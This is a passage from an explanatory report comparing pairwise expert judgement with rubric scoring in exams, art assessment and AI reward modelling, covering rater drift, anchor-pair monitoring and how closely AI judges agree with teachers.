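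Whether comparison is worthwhile depends heavily on how long marking takes. For *Marking reliability studies 2017*, Holmes, Black and Morin of Ofqual, England's exam regulator, had examiners mark, rank and compare 60 answers to each of three history questions. All three methods predicted the students' marks on their other history paper about equally well, with average correlations between 0.56 and 0.58. On the question they examined most closely, five comparisons per answer predicted those marks as well as two markers did, and took 12.5 minutes instead of 30. That looks much better for comparison than Benton and Gallacher's result, but Holmes and colleagues did not time the marking. They assumed it took about as long as ranking, roughly 15 minutes an answer, which is twice Benton and Gallacher's estimate for an essay. They also warn that the statistical model was close to breaking down with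 so few comparisons.

Practice at comparing does not seem to improve marking either. In *Investigating a new method for standardising essay marking using levels-based mark schemes*, Greatorex, Sutch and colleagues (2019) trained ten history examiners in two ways before they marked. The usual training, in which examiners practise applying the mark scheme, led to more reliable marking than training in which they first ranked essays from best to worst.

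### Experts on paintings

The best evidence that a comparison can in itself be a better judgment than a score comes from a study of Chinese painting. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 specialists to assess 150 works, with five specialists for each of three types of painting. They first rated every painting from 1 to 5 on qualities such as brush technique and composition. After two days' rest, they compared the same paintings in pairs on the same qualities, with ties allowed.

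The specialists agreed more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the experts produce the same ranking, was 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the ratings. But the comparisons drew on more judgments, since each painting appeared in about 24 comparisons for every rating an expert gave it. Zhao and colleagues therefore turned each expert's ratings into choices on the same pairs, much as Benton and Gallacher did. Agreement beyond chance was 0.373 for the experts' actual choices and 0.306 for those derived from ratings, and it was higher for the actual choices in 12 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality.

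So making real comparisons did add something here, whereas Benton and Gallacher found that it did not with essays. One likely reason is that a five-point scale forces experts to give the same rating to paintings they could tell apart. Exam marks out of 40 force far fewer such ties. The specialists had also seen all the paintings before they started comparing. The study measured agreement, whereas Benton and Gallacher measured how well the scores predicted something else. Specialists who shared a taste for a certain style would agree more if comparing brought out that taste.

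The extra agreement also took far more expert time, about 108 hours for the comparisons versus about seven for the ratings. When the researchers split each panel in half, the two halves' rankings correlated at 0.836 for comparisons and 0.757 for ratings. By the Spearman-Brown formula, doubling the number of raters would raise the correlation for ratings to about 0.86 and add only about seven hours of work.

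These studies do not support a general rule that people compare better than they score. Comparing worked clearly better than the lawyers' long rubrics, at least on texts where length correlated with quality, and slightly better than a coarse five-point scale. It did not beat experienced examiners' marks. Its more dependable advantages are that each judgment is quick and that experts can start without agreeing on a scale.

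### What the cost means for preference pairs

Walland and Benton's result matters less for AI training, because most of the time their comparisons took went into placing every essay on one common scale, while an AI developer often needs only the better of two answers to the same prompt. At the lawyers' median speeds, scoring both answers against a rubric takes 9.5 minutes, and five lawyers could each compare the pair in the same total time. If each is right two times in three, the majority of the five will be right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for one lawyer's rubric scores. With length balanced, the majority's accuracy falls to about 63 per cent.

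Scores are more useful when a developer needs to know how good an answer is, which comparisons alone cannot show. Zhao and colleagues faced the same problem and used both kinds of judgment. They ordered the paintings using the comparisons, then fixed the scale with a few paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. Two statistical methods gave nearly identical scores with these anchors and noticeably different ones without them. A developer could similarly have experts rate a small sample of answers and use the ratings to decide which reward scores count as acceptable.

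### Rubrics as a reward

A rubric can also replace the reward model. An AI judge checks each of the policy's answers against a list of criteria, and the points become the reward. The main attraction is that developers can see the reasons for a reward. If a medical assistant starts adding needless warnings, the developer can see which criterion rewards them and rewrite it. A reward model trained on choices gives only a number. Schools would also lose the reasons behind scores if exam boards replaced marking with pairwise judgment. *Judges' views on pairwise comparative judgement and rank ordering* (2022) notes that teachers may want to know how examiners reached a score before deciding whether to challenge it. Holmes and colleagues reply that a consensus of many examiners is easier to defend than one person's mark. A consensus may satisfy a student who wants a fair grade, but it does not help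 a developer find out what a policy is learning to exploit.

A rubric misses everything its author did not write down, as well as differences of degree. If two answers get the same points on most criteria, as the lawyers' texts did, the training signal for preferring one comes only from the few remaining criteria.

Recent comparisons of the two as training signals favour rubrics for some tasks, but few are direct. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), policies trained with checklists did much better than policies trained on an AI judge's overall ratings, and at least as well as policies rewarded for matching a reference answer. Neither alternative used a reward model trained on people's choices. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Viswanathan and others made that comparison and found checklists better for teaching a model to follow instructions. Checklists suit this task unusually well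 because instructions already contain criteria, such as the length and language in a request for three short paragraphs in French.

*Open Rubric System* (2026) reports that judgments made with rubrics matched people's preferences better than strong reward models did on four benchmarks. Its AI judge uses the rubric's criteria to compare two answers, so the advantage comes from using criteria and comparison together. A verdict is accepted only if the same answer wins in both presentation orders. Matching preferences on a benchmark also doesn't show that training on these judgments would produce a good policy.

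Zhao and colleagues ran one of the few training experiments in which scores and comparisons came from the same judge, though the judge was an AI model. They had a small vision model assess thousands of paintings, then trained it on its own judgments. Before training, its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.504 with the experts' combined scores. Training on its raw scores raised this to 0.557, while training on the majority vote of its comparisons instead raised it to 0.628. Converting the comparisons into scores on a 1 to 5 scale before training gave the best result, 0.709. The test somewhat favoured comparisons, because the order of the experts' combined scores also came from comparisons.

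Other researchers now use experts' or users' choices to produce the rubrics. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), one AI model writes a rubric for a prompt and another uses it to score each answer separately. The two models are trained alternately so that the answer people preferred gets the higher score. The trained scorer can rate an answer without a second one for comparison, even though all its human data are choices between answers. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) also trains the policy. Its judge compares two of the policy's answers under a generated rubric, and the verdicts that stay the same when the answers' order is reversed become preference pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO).

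A generated rubric can also mislead the judge that uses it. *C2* (2026) creates both helpful and misleading rubrics from about 5,000 preference pairs and trains a reward model with them. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 78.5 per cent on reward-model benchmarks, matching a similar model that used rubrics written by a model four times its size.

Rubrics learned from choices will reflect whatever influenced those choices. If lawyers prefer longer memos, the learned rubric may well reward "thorough coverage of every issue". The developer can at least read that criterion and ask the lawyers whether they want it.

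None of these experiments trained one policy on a panel's pairwise choices and another on the same panel's rubric scores. Yang and colleagues trained no models, so the lawyers' results show which method better recovered an intended order, but not which would produce a better legal assistant. Yang and colleagues suggest using their data to fit a separate reward model to each kind of judgment, then testing both models on tasks not used for fitting. With only 30 tasks, such a test might detect only a large difference.

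## How a pool of experts changes its standards over time

Experts' standards can change while a developer is still collecting their judgments, whether they compare answers or score them. But the fitted model treats choices made in January and December as evidence of the same standard. Exam boards face the same problem from year to year, and their researchers have developed several ways to measure it.

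### Harsher, less accurate, or of a different mind

Rater drift is a change over time in how severely or accurately a judge assesses the same work, or in the standard the judge applies. These three kinds of drift affect pairwise choices in very different ways.

Pairwise choice cancels a general increase in one judge's severity, just as it cancels differences in strictness between judges. If the judge takes the same amount, c, off every script, the difference between two scripts with scores a and b is still (a − c) − (b − c) = a − b. But if the judge starts deducting more for every spelling mistake, the change does not cancel, because a script with many mistakes loses more than a script with few.

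A judge who becomes less accurate, perhaps from boredom, makes the scripts look closer in quality without changing their order. If script A is 0.8 logits above script B, halving the judge's consistency cuts A's win rate from 69 to 60 per cent.

The most serious change is in what the panel counts as good. Suppose answer A scores 2 for accuracy and 0 for style, and answer B scores 0 for accuracy and 2 for style. If the panel weights accuracy at 0.7 and style at 0.3, A is worth 1.4 and B 0.6, and A wins 69 per cent of the time. If the weights shift to 0.4 for accuracy and 0.6 for style, A is worth 0.8 and B 1.2, and A wins only 40 per cent of the time, even though the answers are the same and the judges are just as careful.

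If a developer pools equal numbers of choices from the two periods, A wins about 55 per cent, which matches neither period's standard. A keeps a majority in the pooled data until about two-thirds of the choices come from the later period. A reward model fitted to all the data could therefore keep scoring A higher long after the panel has stopped preferring it.

### How much exam raters drift

Most of the evidence comes from people who give marks, so it includes changes in severity that pairwise choices would cancel.

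Raters' standards can keep changing even with practice. Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey (2015), in *Trends in Classroom Observation Scores*, analysed two years of scores that observers gave to lessons by 458 middle-school teachers. The observers' severity changed most in their first days but kept drifting for nearly two years. Their levels of severity did not converge, and the differences between them seem to have grown.

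By contrast, essay raters in the Golden State Examination, a Californian school exam, drifted towards the mean. Hoskens and Wilson (2001) found this in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items* by estimating each rater's severity in five successive periods. Hoskens and Wilson also tried to test whether feedback helped, but the comparison with a control group failed, which they blamed on contamination among the "table leaders" who passed the feedback on. A developer can't count on a panel converging by itself, and even a panel that does converge may settle on the wrong standard.

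Raters can also change in ways other than severity. In *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, Myford and Wolfe (2009) studied the scoring of the 2002 Advanced Placement exam in English literature, which American students take for college credit. They found that some raters became more or less accurate as scoring went on, while others changed how they used particular points on the scale. A rater who stops giving top marks would not be a problem in pairwise judgment, which uses no marks, but a loss of accuracy would still matter.

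Drift is hard to detect in ordinary marking because each Advanced Placement essay normally gets only one rating. If a reader's marks fall in the final days, the reader may have become harsher or the essays may have been weaker. In *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP English Literature and Composition Examination*, Wolfe, Myford and colleagues (2007) had a panel of very experienced readers choose benchmark essays and agree on a rating for each, then distributed copies among the other readers during the scoring. Because those readers rated the same essays, the researchers could separate differences between readers from differences between essays.

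A study of medical students' clinical exams shows why this control matters. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* found no significant linear trend in the ordinary scores over the course of an exam. But examiners also scored recorded performances inserted into the exam, and they scored the same recordings 1.3 points (6.2 per cent) lower when they saw them late instead of early. The effect is small, about a third of a standard deviation, but it must come from the examiners because the recordings did not change.

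In a large pool of trained raters, individual changes can average out. Palermo's *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) used a school English test in which 5 per cent of the responses raters scored were hidden benchmarks. This gave 644,670 scores by 1,329 raters, on a scale from 0 to 2. The average rater was a point off on roughly one response in seven. The workforce's overall accuracy did not change noticeably over time, although individual raters varied considerably from day to day.

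Palermo also found that raters' results on a qualifying test predicted their later accuracy, while their experience and education did not. A developer replacing experts who leave could therefore test newcomers on some real pairs before relying on their CVs.

The effect on students' results can also be small over longer periods. Measurement Incorporated, the scoring company where Palermo works, summarises its researchers' study of a school test given yearly from 2016 to 2018. Mathematics scoring was fairly stable, and raters became slightly harsher on short English answers. On essays, they became slightly harsher on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The total effect was less than one point on tests whose scores spanned 432 to 582 points. However, these raters used a fixed rubric and were constantly checked, unlike a panel that chooses freely between answers.

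### Rescoring old papers

Testing organisations also check for drift by giving old papers to new scorers. If the new scores are lower, scoring has probably become harsher. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) describes the usual ways to choose the old papers: equal numbers at each score, numbers in proportion to how often each score was originally given, or a mixture.

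The choice of which papers to rescore can make standards appear to drift when they haven't. Suppose 80 per cent of papers deserve to pass, and every scorer makes the right decision 90 per cent of the time. The original team will pass 74 per cent of the papers. Now an equally accurate team rescores a sample in which half the papers originally passed and half failed. The new team will pass 61 per cent of this sample, compared with the original team's 50 per cent, so it looks more lenient. The difference arises because about 31 per cent of the failed papers deserved to pass, and the new team corrected most of those mistakes.

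Weighting the two halves by their true shares, 74 and 26 per cent, brings the new team's pass rate back to 74 per cent. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) recommends caution even after reweighting. It shows that the rate of exact agreement and the usual test for a change in the average can both mislead, and that reweighting corrects the expected values but does not guarantee that the ordinary significance tests work.

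### Carrying a standard into a new year

Comparative judgement can link two years through anchor scripts, whose values the board already knows. Suppose three anchors had values of −1.0, 0.2 and 1.4 last year, and this year's judges place them at −1.6, −0.3 and 0.7. The new values are 0.6 lower on average, so the board adds 0.6 to every new script's value. A script at 0.5 on the new scale is therefore at 1.1 on the old one.

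This corrects for the arbitrary zero point of each scale, and the spread of the anchors lets the board correct for a change in the unit too. Neither adjustment can correct for a change in what judges value. If answers A and B from the earlier example served as anchors, A would move from 1.4 to 0.8 and B from 0.6 to 1.2. The average is 1.0 both times, so the link would show no shift, even though B now ranks above A. The board therefore has to check how each anchor moved as well as the average.

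Another method is to have the same judges compare old scripts directly with new ones. Leech, Gill and colleagues (2022), in *The Accuracy and Validity of the Simplified Pairs Method of Comparative Judgement*, tested a quick version on mathematics and science exams made up mostly of short questions. Experienced judges compared scripts from two sittings of the same test, and the researchers used their choices to estimate how much harder one exam paper was than the other. In mathematics, but not in science, this estimate was close to the one from statistical equating, which works out the difference from test results.

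Leech and colleagues suggest that the exams' content or the particular judges may explain the difference. A known risk is that judges don't allow for the difficulty of the questions, so a good answer to an easy question impresses them more than an equally good answer to a hard one. An earlier experiment with English literature scripts suggested that judges can make this allowance, but the science result shows that a board can't assume they will.

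In related trials on other subjects, about a third of the judges had trouble choosing between scripts with different strengths, such as technical accuracy and "flair". If judges are unsure how to weigh these qualities in one session, they could easily weigh them differently in the next.

### A-level mathematics from 1964 to 2012

*Fifty years of A-level mathematics* (Jones, Wheadon and colleagues, 2016) is the most ambitious attempt to compare standards over time. A-levels are the exams that students in England usually take at 18, and newspapers regularly complain that they have become easier. The researchers found 66 suitable pure mathematics scripts from 1964, 1968, 1996 and 2012 in the exam regulator's archive. They had six scripts per year for each grade studied (A, B and E), except that no B scripts survived from 1996.

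To hide the scripts' age, the researchers had all the questions typeset again and the answers copied out by one person. They split the scripts into 546 answers to single questions. Twenty doctoral students in mathematics made 250 comparisons each, choosing "which student you think is the better mathematician". None of them guessed that the study was about standards over time. The scale separation reliability (SSR) was 0.80.

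The judges placed work that earned a B in 2012 at about the level of work that earned an E, the lowest pass, in the 1960s, though the B figure is based on only six scripts. Standards seem to have fallen between 1968 and 1996. From 1996 to 2012, the average for A and E scripts rose by 0.29 on the judges' scale, with a 95 per cent interval from a fall of 0.54 to a rise of 1.12. The study found no decline since the 1990s, but it had so few scripts that it could have missed a moderate one.

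Jones and colleagues checked whether the judges had simply favoured students with easier questions. They wrote a perfect answer to each of 48 questions from the four years, and 18 of the judges compared these answers. That bias should have reversed the order of the years, but the 1960s came out ahead again. The result makes the bias unlikely, but because every answer deserved full marks, it also shows that the questions themselves influenced the judges' choices. Part of the decline in the main study may reflect what the exam papers asked students to do.

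No More Marking, whose founder Wheadon was one of the researchers, points to the growth in student numbers to explain the decline. Between 5 and 10 per cent of students took A-levels in the 1960s and about half do today, so keeping the old grade standards would have meant failing a large share of them. Grades can also become more generous while students' mathematics stays the same or improves.

These findings all describe how old work looks to today's judges. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that past experts may have valued different things, and that no objective comparison over time is possible. They describe an earlier study in which examiners marked scripts from 1963 using criteria from 1973. The syllabus had changed in between, so the examiners ignored achievements by the 1963 students that no longer fitted the criteria.

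Judging by today's standard will often favour recent work, because schools teach what people currently value. A student in 1964 who had practised a now unfashionable kind of proof would get little credit for it. If the judges in the A-level study had this bias, the real decline was larger than reported. But research mathematicians may admire the kind of mathematics that schools have stopped teaching, in which case they would favour older work instead.

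A fixed test avoids the problem of changing judges but has its own problems. Jones and colleagues cite work by Coe that compared A-level grades with scores on a separate ability test. Coe's comparison suggested that the standard for mathematics grades fell by more than three grades between 1988 and 2006, a much steeper fall than the judges found. However, the syllabus changed substantially in that time, and the ability test changed slightly too.

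Old labels may reflect a standard that the experts no longer hold. For an AI developer, the current standard is usually the right one, because the policy will serve current users. The developer can ask current experts to judge old pairs again and train on their new choices.

### Old labels in preference data

A panel's preferences can change when its membership changes, even if no judge changes their mind. Suppose 15 of a panel's 20 experts give accuracy a weight of 0.7 and style 0.3, while the other five give accuracy 0.4 and style 0.6. Answer A from the earlier example wins 62 per cent of the panel's choices. If staff turnover leaves five experts in the first group and 15 in the second, A wins 47 per cent.

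New instructions can change the pool's standards overnight. If a developer first asks judges to choose the more helpful answer and later tells them to penalise unsupported claims, the dataset contains two standards. Recording the instruction version with each label would at least let the developer fit the two periods separately.

Experts' taste may also shift as they read more AI text. A lawyer might find an answer with neat headings and a confident summary well organised after seeing ten like it, but formulaic after seeing a thousand. None of the studies here measured this shift, but it would change how much weight experts give to style, and pairwise choice does not cancel that change.

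Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, propose giving old labels less weight. They let the scores in the Bradley-Terry model change over time and adapt direct preference optimisation (DPO) to estimate the current ones. Their method multiplies the loss for each pair by

γ^(T − t − 1)

where t is the time step at which the judge made the choice, T is the present, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, a choice from the most recent step counts fully and a choice from 14 steps earlier counts about half.

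Discounting older labels reduces the statistical information available. Over 100 time steps with equal numbers of labels, a γ of 0.95 leaves about as much information as 39 steps of fully weighted labels. If γ is too low, the scores are noisy because they depend on few labels, and if it is too high, they lag behind changes in the judges' standards. The mathematical guarantees are also weaker than those for a fixed reward. For a simple type of policy, Son and colleagues' bound on the loss from imperfect learning shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. Standard bounds for a fixed reward shrink with the square root, so halving them takes four times as much.

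The researchers tested the method by simulating drift. In one experiment, they labelled early pairs with one reward model and later pairs with another. In another, they gradually shifted survey opinions from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Ordinary DPO predicted the final opinions about 55 per cent of the time, while the discounted version did so more than 60 per cent of the time. The discounted version's largest advantage in any experiment was about 20 percentage points, when the change was recent and reversed most of the labels.

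Real experts are unlikely to change their minds that much. When the switch between reward models changed 70 per cent of the labels or fewer, the discounted method did about as well as ordinary DPO. A panel that began to care more about style would reverse its choice mainly on pairs where the more accurate answer was the worse written, which might be a small share of the data. Discounting also assumes that the newest labels are the best. If careless newcomers supplied them, discounting would give more weight to careless labels.

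*PREFER* (2026) describes a system that learns which aspects of a product matter to a user and summarises reviews accordingly. When a simulated user's interests changed, the system's estimates lagged because feedback arrived only after each summary. A version that picked reviews partly at random recovered better than one that did not, and the paper suggests that randomness kept it from getting stuck on its early choices. Likewise, a developer who shows experts only the kinds of answers they used to like will be slow to find out that the experts now prefer something else.

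### When the answers change and the standard does not

A reward model can also become outdated when its judges have not changed. If the policy improves, it writes answers unlike any in the training data, and the features that used to separate good answers from bad ones may no longer do so. For example, obvious arithmetic errors might identify an older model's wrong answers, while a newer model gets the arithmetic right but makes wrong assumptions.

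Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, isolated this effect by using questions with known answers, so the standard could not change. They trained AI judges to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer from the same language model. The answers came from older, weaker models, which solved 17 to 26 per cent of a set of difficult mathematics problems at the first attempt, and newer, stronger ones, which solved 42 to 50 per cent. The researchers trained three judge models in three ways each, giving nine set-ups.

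| Comparison on the mathematics problems | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Judge trained on older models' answers: newer answers compared with older ones | −6.2 to −0.9 |
| Newer answers: judge trained on newer answers compared with judge trained on older ones | +0.3 to +7.6 |
| Older answers: judge trained on newer answers compared with judge trained on older ones | −3.3 to +2.1 |

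The second row is better evidence than the first because both judges faced the same answers. Retraining always helped, though in some set-ups very little. The drop in the first row could mean that newer models' mistakes are harder to spot. The newer answers were not harder for every judge, though, since judges trained on newer answers were more accurate on those than on older ones in eight of the nine set-ups.

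Existing judges can be updated without retraining them from scratch. Singh and colleagues continued training judges on newer answers after first training them on older ones with DPO. This reduced the drop on newer answers for all three models, from 5.5 to 2.9 points, from 1.6 to 0.4 and from 3.2 to 0.8. The newer models in the study came out only months after the older ones, so a reward model may need updating often.

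The judge's accuracy was also up to 10.2 points lower on questions it had not seen in training than on new answers to familiar questions. A drop in a reward model's accuracy may therefore come from new prompts, new answers or new preferences. Retraining on current outputs labelled by the old standard would help with new prompts and answers, but only fresh expert choices can capture a new preference. Collecting these choices while the policy trains also helps keep the reward model up to date with the policy's outputs.

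### Monitoring with repeated anchor pairs

A developer can separate these causes by adapting the exam boards' benchmark essays. They keep a set of anchor pairs, whose prompts and answers never change, and regularly mix them in with new pairs. In each period, experts also judge a random sample of the policy's latest outputs, and the developer checks how often the reward model predicts their choices.

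| What has changed | Experts' choices on anchor pairs | Reward model's accuracy on new outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Judges are harsher | No change | No change |
| Judges are less accurate | Win rates move towards 50 per cent | Falls |
| Judges value different qualities | Win rates shift where those qualities conflict | Falls where those qualities conflict |
| Outputs are different | No change | May fall |

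The anchor set needs some pairs with an obvious winner, to detect carelessness. It also needs pairs in which one answer is more accurate and the other is better written, to detect a change in what judges value. Judges should not know which pairs are anchors. The developer should vary the order of the answers and wait several weeks before showing a judge the same pair again. Experts may still remember a striking answer, so the developer should hold some anchors in reserve.

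The number of votes needed depends on how small a change the developer wants to detect. If the weight on accuracy falls from 0.7 to 0.4, A's win rate falls from 69 to 40 per cent, and about 43 votes per period on pairs of this type would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. If the weight falls only to 0.6, A's win rate falls to 60 per cent, and the same chance of detection takes about 430 votes per period. That is about 14 hours of expert time at the 1.9 minutes per choice that the lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study needed. If anchors make up 5 per cent of the work, as in the school test that Palermo studied, a developer who collects 10,000 choices a month would get 500 anchor votes. These calculations treat votes as independent, so a panel of a few experts would need more votes.

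Anchors, the previously judged pairs that later experts judge again, should be a random sample of the pairs within each type. If the developer kept only the pairs on which all the earlier experts agreed, ordinary disagreement among later experts would look like a change in standards. A biased sample of old exam papers misleads testing organisations in the same way.

When win rates shift, the developer should first look at the experts who judged the anchors in both periods. If their choices are stable, the change comes from new members of the panel. If their choices have changed, they may be tired, or they may have learned something. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes how testing programmes retrain or dismiss raters who disagree too often with expert scores on hidden responses, or have others rescore their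 work. That suits a fixed rubric, but it could do harm on a panel of doctors, because a new guideline may change which treatment is right. The anchor pairs would then need new labels, and doctors who still agreed with the old labels would need retraining.

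## How closely AI judges and reward models reproduce expert choices

Experts who spend time on anchor pairs have less time for new ones, so a developer has good reason to let an AI model make most of the choices. The developer can give a general-purpose model criteria and ask which of two pieces is better, or train a model on experts' past choices. Schools in England have tried prompting on a large scale, but few researchers have tried training.

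### AI judges in English schools

No More Marking, which sells comparative judgement to schools, began offering AI judges in 2025. Pupils still write by hand, but an AI model transcribes each script and an AI judge compares the transcripts in pairs. The company told a reader that it prompts the judge with relevant criteria, so the judges are general language models following instructions rather than reward models trained on teachers' choices.

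The first trial covered 5,251 Year 7 pupils (aged 11 and 12) at 44 schools, who wrote about improving the environment. According to No More Marking's *So, can AI assess writing?*, the AI agreed with 81 per cent of the teachers' 3,640 choices. In the company's previous Year 7 assessment, which had only human judges, agreement among the judges was 87 per cent. The company published later results in *Can AI assist the Comparative Judgement of primary writing?*, *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* and *Updates from our AI assessment projects*.

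| Assessment | Pieces of work | Teachers' choices | AI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, Year 7 | 5,251 | 3,640 | 81% |
| Writing, Year 6 | 3,851 | 3,825 | 82% |
| Writing, Years 7 to 9 | about 70,000 | 133,983 | 83% |
| History | just over 4,000 | not given | 77% |

In an earlier experiment, described in No More Marking's *Superintelligent judges*, an AI judge changed 23 per cent of its choices when the two scripts swapped places. In the 2025 trial, the AI made every decision twice to remove this bias, according to Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could 'revolutionise' assessment*.

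The company also compared the scores of 2,297 pupils in the first trial with their scores from an assessment the previous September, and found a correlation of 0.65. The year before, September and May scores correlated at 0.58, though the longer gap between sessions may explain the lower figure. The company had earlier asked AI models to mark scripts one at a time. Those marks correlated at only 0.5 with pupils' other results, whereas human comparisons usually reach 0.7 or more.

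In a Year 3 assessment, nearly half the schools chose AI judges. Their pupils had the same average score as the others, 493, but the scores were less spread out, with a standard deviation of 39 rather than 46. The company does not know why. Because the schools chose their own judging method, the two groups of pupils may also have differed.

### What 83 per cent agreement means

Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), who are the company's director of education and its chief executive, compare the AI's 82 to 83 per cent with the roughly 85 per cent of comparisons on which "two humans" agree. Whether the two figures are comparable depends on how the company calculated them.

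No More Marking says it calculates the 83 per cent AI figure by combining all the human and AI choices into one scale, then counting how often a teacher picked the script that ended up higher. Most of the choices behind the scale came from the AI. The figure therefore measures agreement between one teacher's choice and a pooled scale, not between one teacher and one AI judge. The scale also includes the teacher's own choice, which raises the agreement slightly.

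The company's accounts of the trials do not explain what the human figure measures. It could be the rate at which two teachers who saw the same pair chose the same script, as Christodoulou and Wheadon's wording suggests, but a session with thousands of scripts produces few such pairs. It could also be the rate at which teachers' choices matched a scale fitted to human choices. The software already makes a similar check. No More Marking's *Judging* help pages describe how schools can look up the probability that a judge's decision was "correct".

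Suppose first that 85 per cent is agreement between two teachers. Let p be the chance that a teacher picks the script that most teachers would pick, and assume that teachers err independently and at the same rate. Two teachers agree if both match this consensus or both miss it, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.85

which gives p = 0.92. Let q be the chance that the AI-based scale matches the consensus. Then

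pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.83

which gives q = 0.89. Agreement with the consensus is higher than agreement with individuals, because some disagreements are the teacher's mistake.

Suppose instead that the 85 per cent figure measures agreement with a human scale. If that scale represents the consensus, p is 0.85, and two teachers would agree on only about 75 per cent of pairs. The second equation then gives q = 0.97.

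| What the human 85 per cent measures | One teacher matches the consensus | The AI-based scale matches the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Two teachers choosing between the same scripts | 92% | 89% |
| Teachers' choices against a human scale | 85% | 97% |

The published figures could therefore mean that the AI-based scale is slightly less accurate than one teacher or much more accurate. The second would not be surprising, since the scale pools about twenty choices per script. A single AI choice would be less accurate than the scale in either case.

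The AI-based scale looks worse in the first trial if the human figure of 87 per cent measures agreement between two teachers. A teacher would then match the consensus 93 per cent of the time, while the scale's 81 per cent would mean that it matched the consensus 86 per cent of the time, so the scale would differ from the consensus twice as often. The history result is harder to interpret because the company doesn't say how often history teachers agree with one another. The scale matches their consensus 82 per cent of the time if they agree on 85 per cent of pairs, and 85 per cent of the time if they agree on only 80 per cent.

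These calculations assume that the AI's errors are independent of the teachers'. If both favour long essays, the AI will match the consensus more often without being better at judging writing. Christodoulou and Wheadon report that AI judges agree with one another more than human judges do and usually produce more reliable scales. OPRAISE's AI markers also agreed closely with one another, but they shared errors that the examiners did not make.

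### Errors on close pairs and distant pairs

An agreement rate counts every disagreement equally, although some are much stronger evidence of a mistake than others. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the better of two scripts 0.2 logits apart wins only 55 per cent of the time, so choosing the other is hardly evidence of a bad judge. With a gap of 4 logits, the better script wins 98 per cent of the time, and choosing the other is strong evidence of a mistake.

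Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, simulated AI judges that each agreed with human choices 60 per cent of the time but made their errors on different pairs. Judges whose errors fell mostly on distant pairs ranked the items much less accurately. Errors on close pairs do less harm because they tend to cancel out and swap only items that were nearly equal.

The researchers then tested six small language models on 200 school texts that teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and on 200 student essays with human marks. Each model judged every pair twice, once in each order. On the school texts, Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict both times on only 22 per cent of pairs, while GPT-5.4-nano did so on 78 per cent. Yet their rankings correlated almost equally well with the teachers' scale, at 0.68 and 0.69. Across the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation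 between consistency and ranking accuracy was 0.90 for the quarter of pairs whose texts were furthest apart. For the closest quarter, it was 0.25 and not statistically significant.

Close pairs still matter for training because, if a policy already writes good answers, most of the pairs its reward model has to separate will be close. Brocai and Becker make a similar point about leaderboards of strong models. Developers should therefore report accuracy separately for close and distant pairs, which requires several votes per pair or enough comparisons to fit a scale.

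No More Marking reports how far apart the scripts were when its AI and teachers disagreed. Its scale runs from about 300 to 700, with a standard deviation of about 40, according to *Can you find the AI howler?*. We can use these figures to work out what the Bradley-Terry model would predict, assuming that scores follow a bell curve, the software pairs scripts at random, and teachers choose as the model predicts from the gap on the scale. For teachers to agree with the scale 83 per cent of the time, 40 points must be worth about 2 logits.

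| Gap between scripts when teacher and AI disagreed | Predicted share of disagreements | Reported share (133,983 choices) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points or less | 50% | 50% |
| 45 points or less | 91% | 90% |
| 67 points or less | 98% | 97% |
| More than 80 points | 0.6% | 1.4% |

The model's predictions closely match the observed disagreements except at the largest gaps between scripts, where the company counted 324 disagreements and the model predicts about 150. Teachers sometimes clicking the wrong button could explain the excess, since they can do that however far apart the scripts are.

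The company regards the small size of most disagreements as more important evidence than the agreement rate. This pattern does show that gross errors are rare, but it would also appear if teachers and AI consistently valued somewhat different things, because two scales that correlate imperfectly also disagree mostly about scripts that are close together. To test whether the disagreements come from teachers' mistakes or from a different standard, the company could send a random sample of disputed pairs to several more teachers without telling them about the dispute. Most of them would side with the AI if the first teacher had made a mistake, and with the first teacher if the AI applied a different standard.

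### Handwriting and the largest disagreements

No More Marking instead reviewed the largest disagreements, and attributed all of the top ten in its first trial to human error. Some teachers had clicked the wrong button, and others had marked down a script for its handwriting. No More Marking's *Can AI solve handwriting bias?* describes a teacher who looked again at one of these pairs and accepted that poor handwriting had unduly influenced her. The handwriting explanation is plausible because, in Chambers and Cunningham's experiment, easier-to-read handwriting raised scripts by 0.93 logits on average.

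The company combines twenty judgments of each script and expects their errors and biases to cancel out, though it does not claim that this completely removes handwriting bias. A preference for neat handwriting that most teachers share would remain, even with more teachers. An AI judge that reads a transcript avoids this bias because it cannot see the handwriting.

But transcription introduces an error in the opposite direction. No More Marking's *Solving marking at scale!* (2026) acknowledges that the AI sometimes adds sense that was not in the original when it transcribes a script, so a messy script may score too highly. The results look the same as they would under handwriting bias, because in both cases the teacher places a messy script lower than the AI does, so only a careful reading of the original can show which of them was right.

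No More Marking has qualified its early claim that humans caused all the large disagreements. In March 2026, its *What to do if you spot an AI error* attributed most of them to humans and a small number to the AI, typically on unusual work such as a very short response to an essay task. It names faulty transcription as the most common source of AI error and says the company does not use AI to judge the work of Year 1 pupils, who are five or six. The company conducted these reviews of a product it sells, although it also asked schools to check the disagreements.

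### Nine AI choices for every human one

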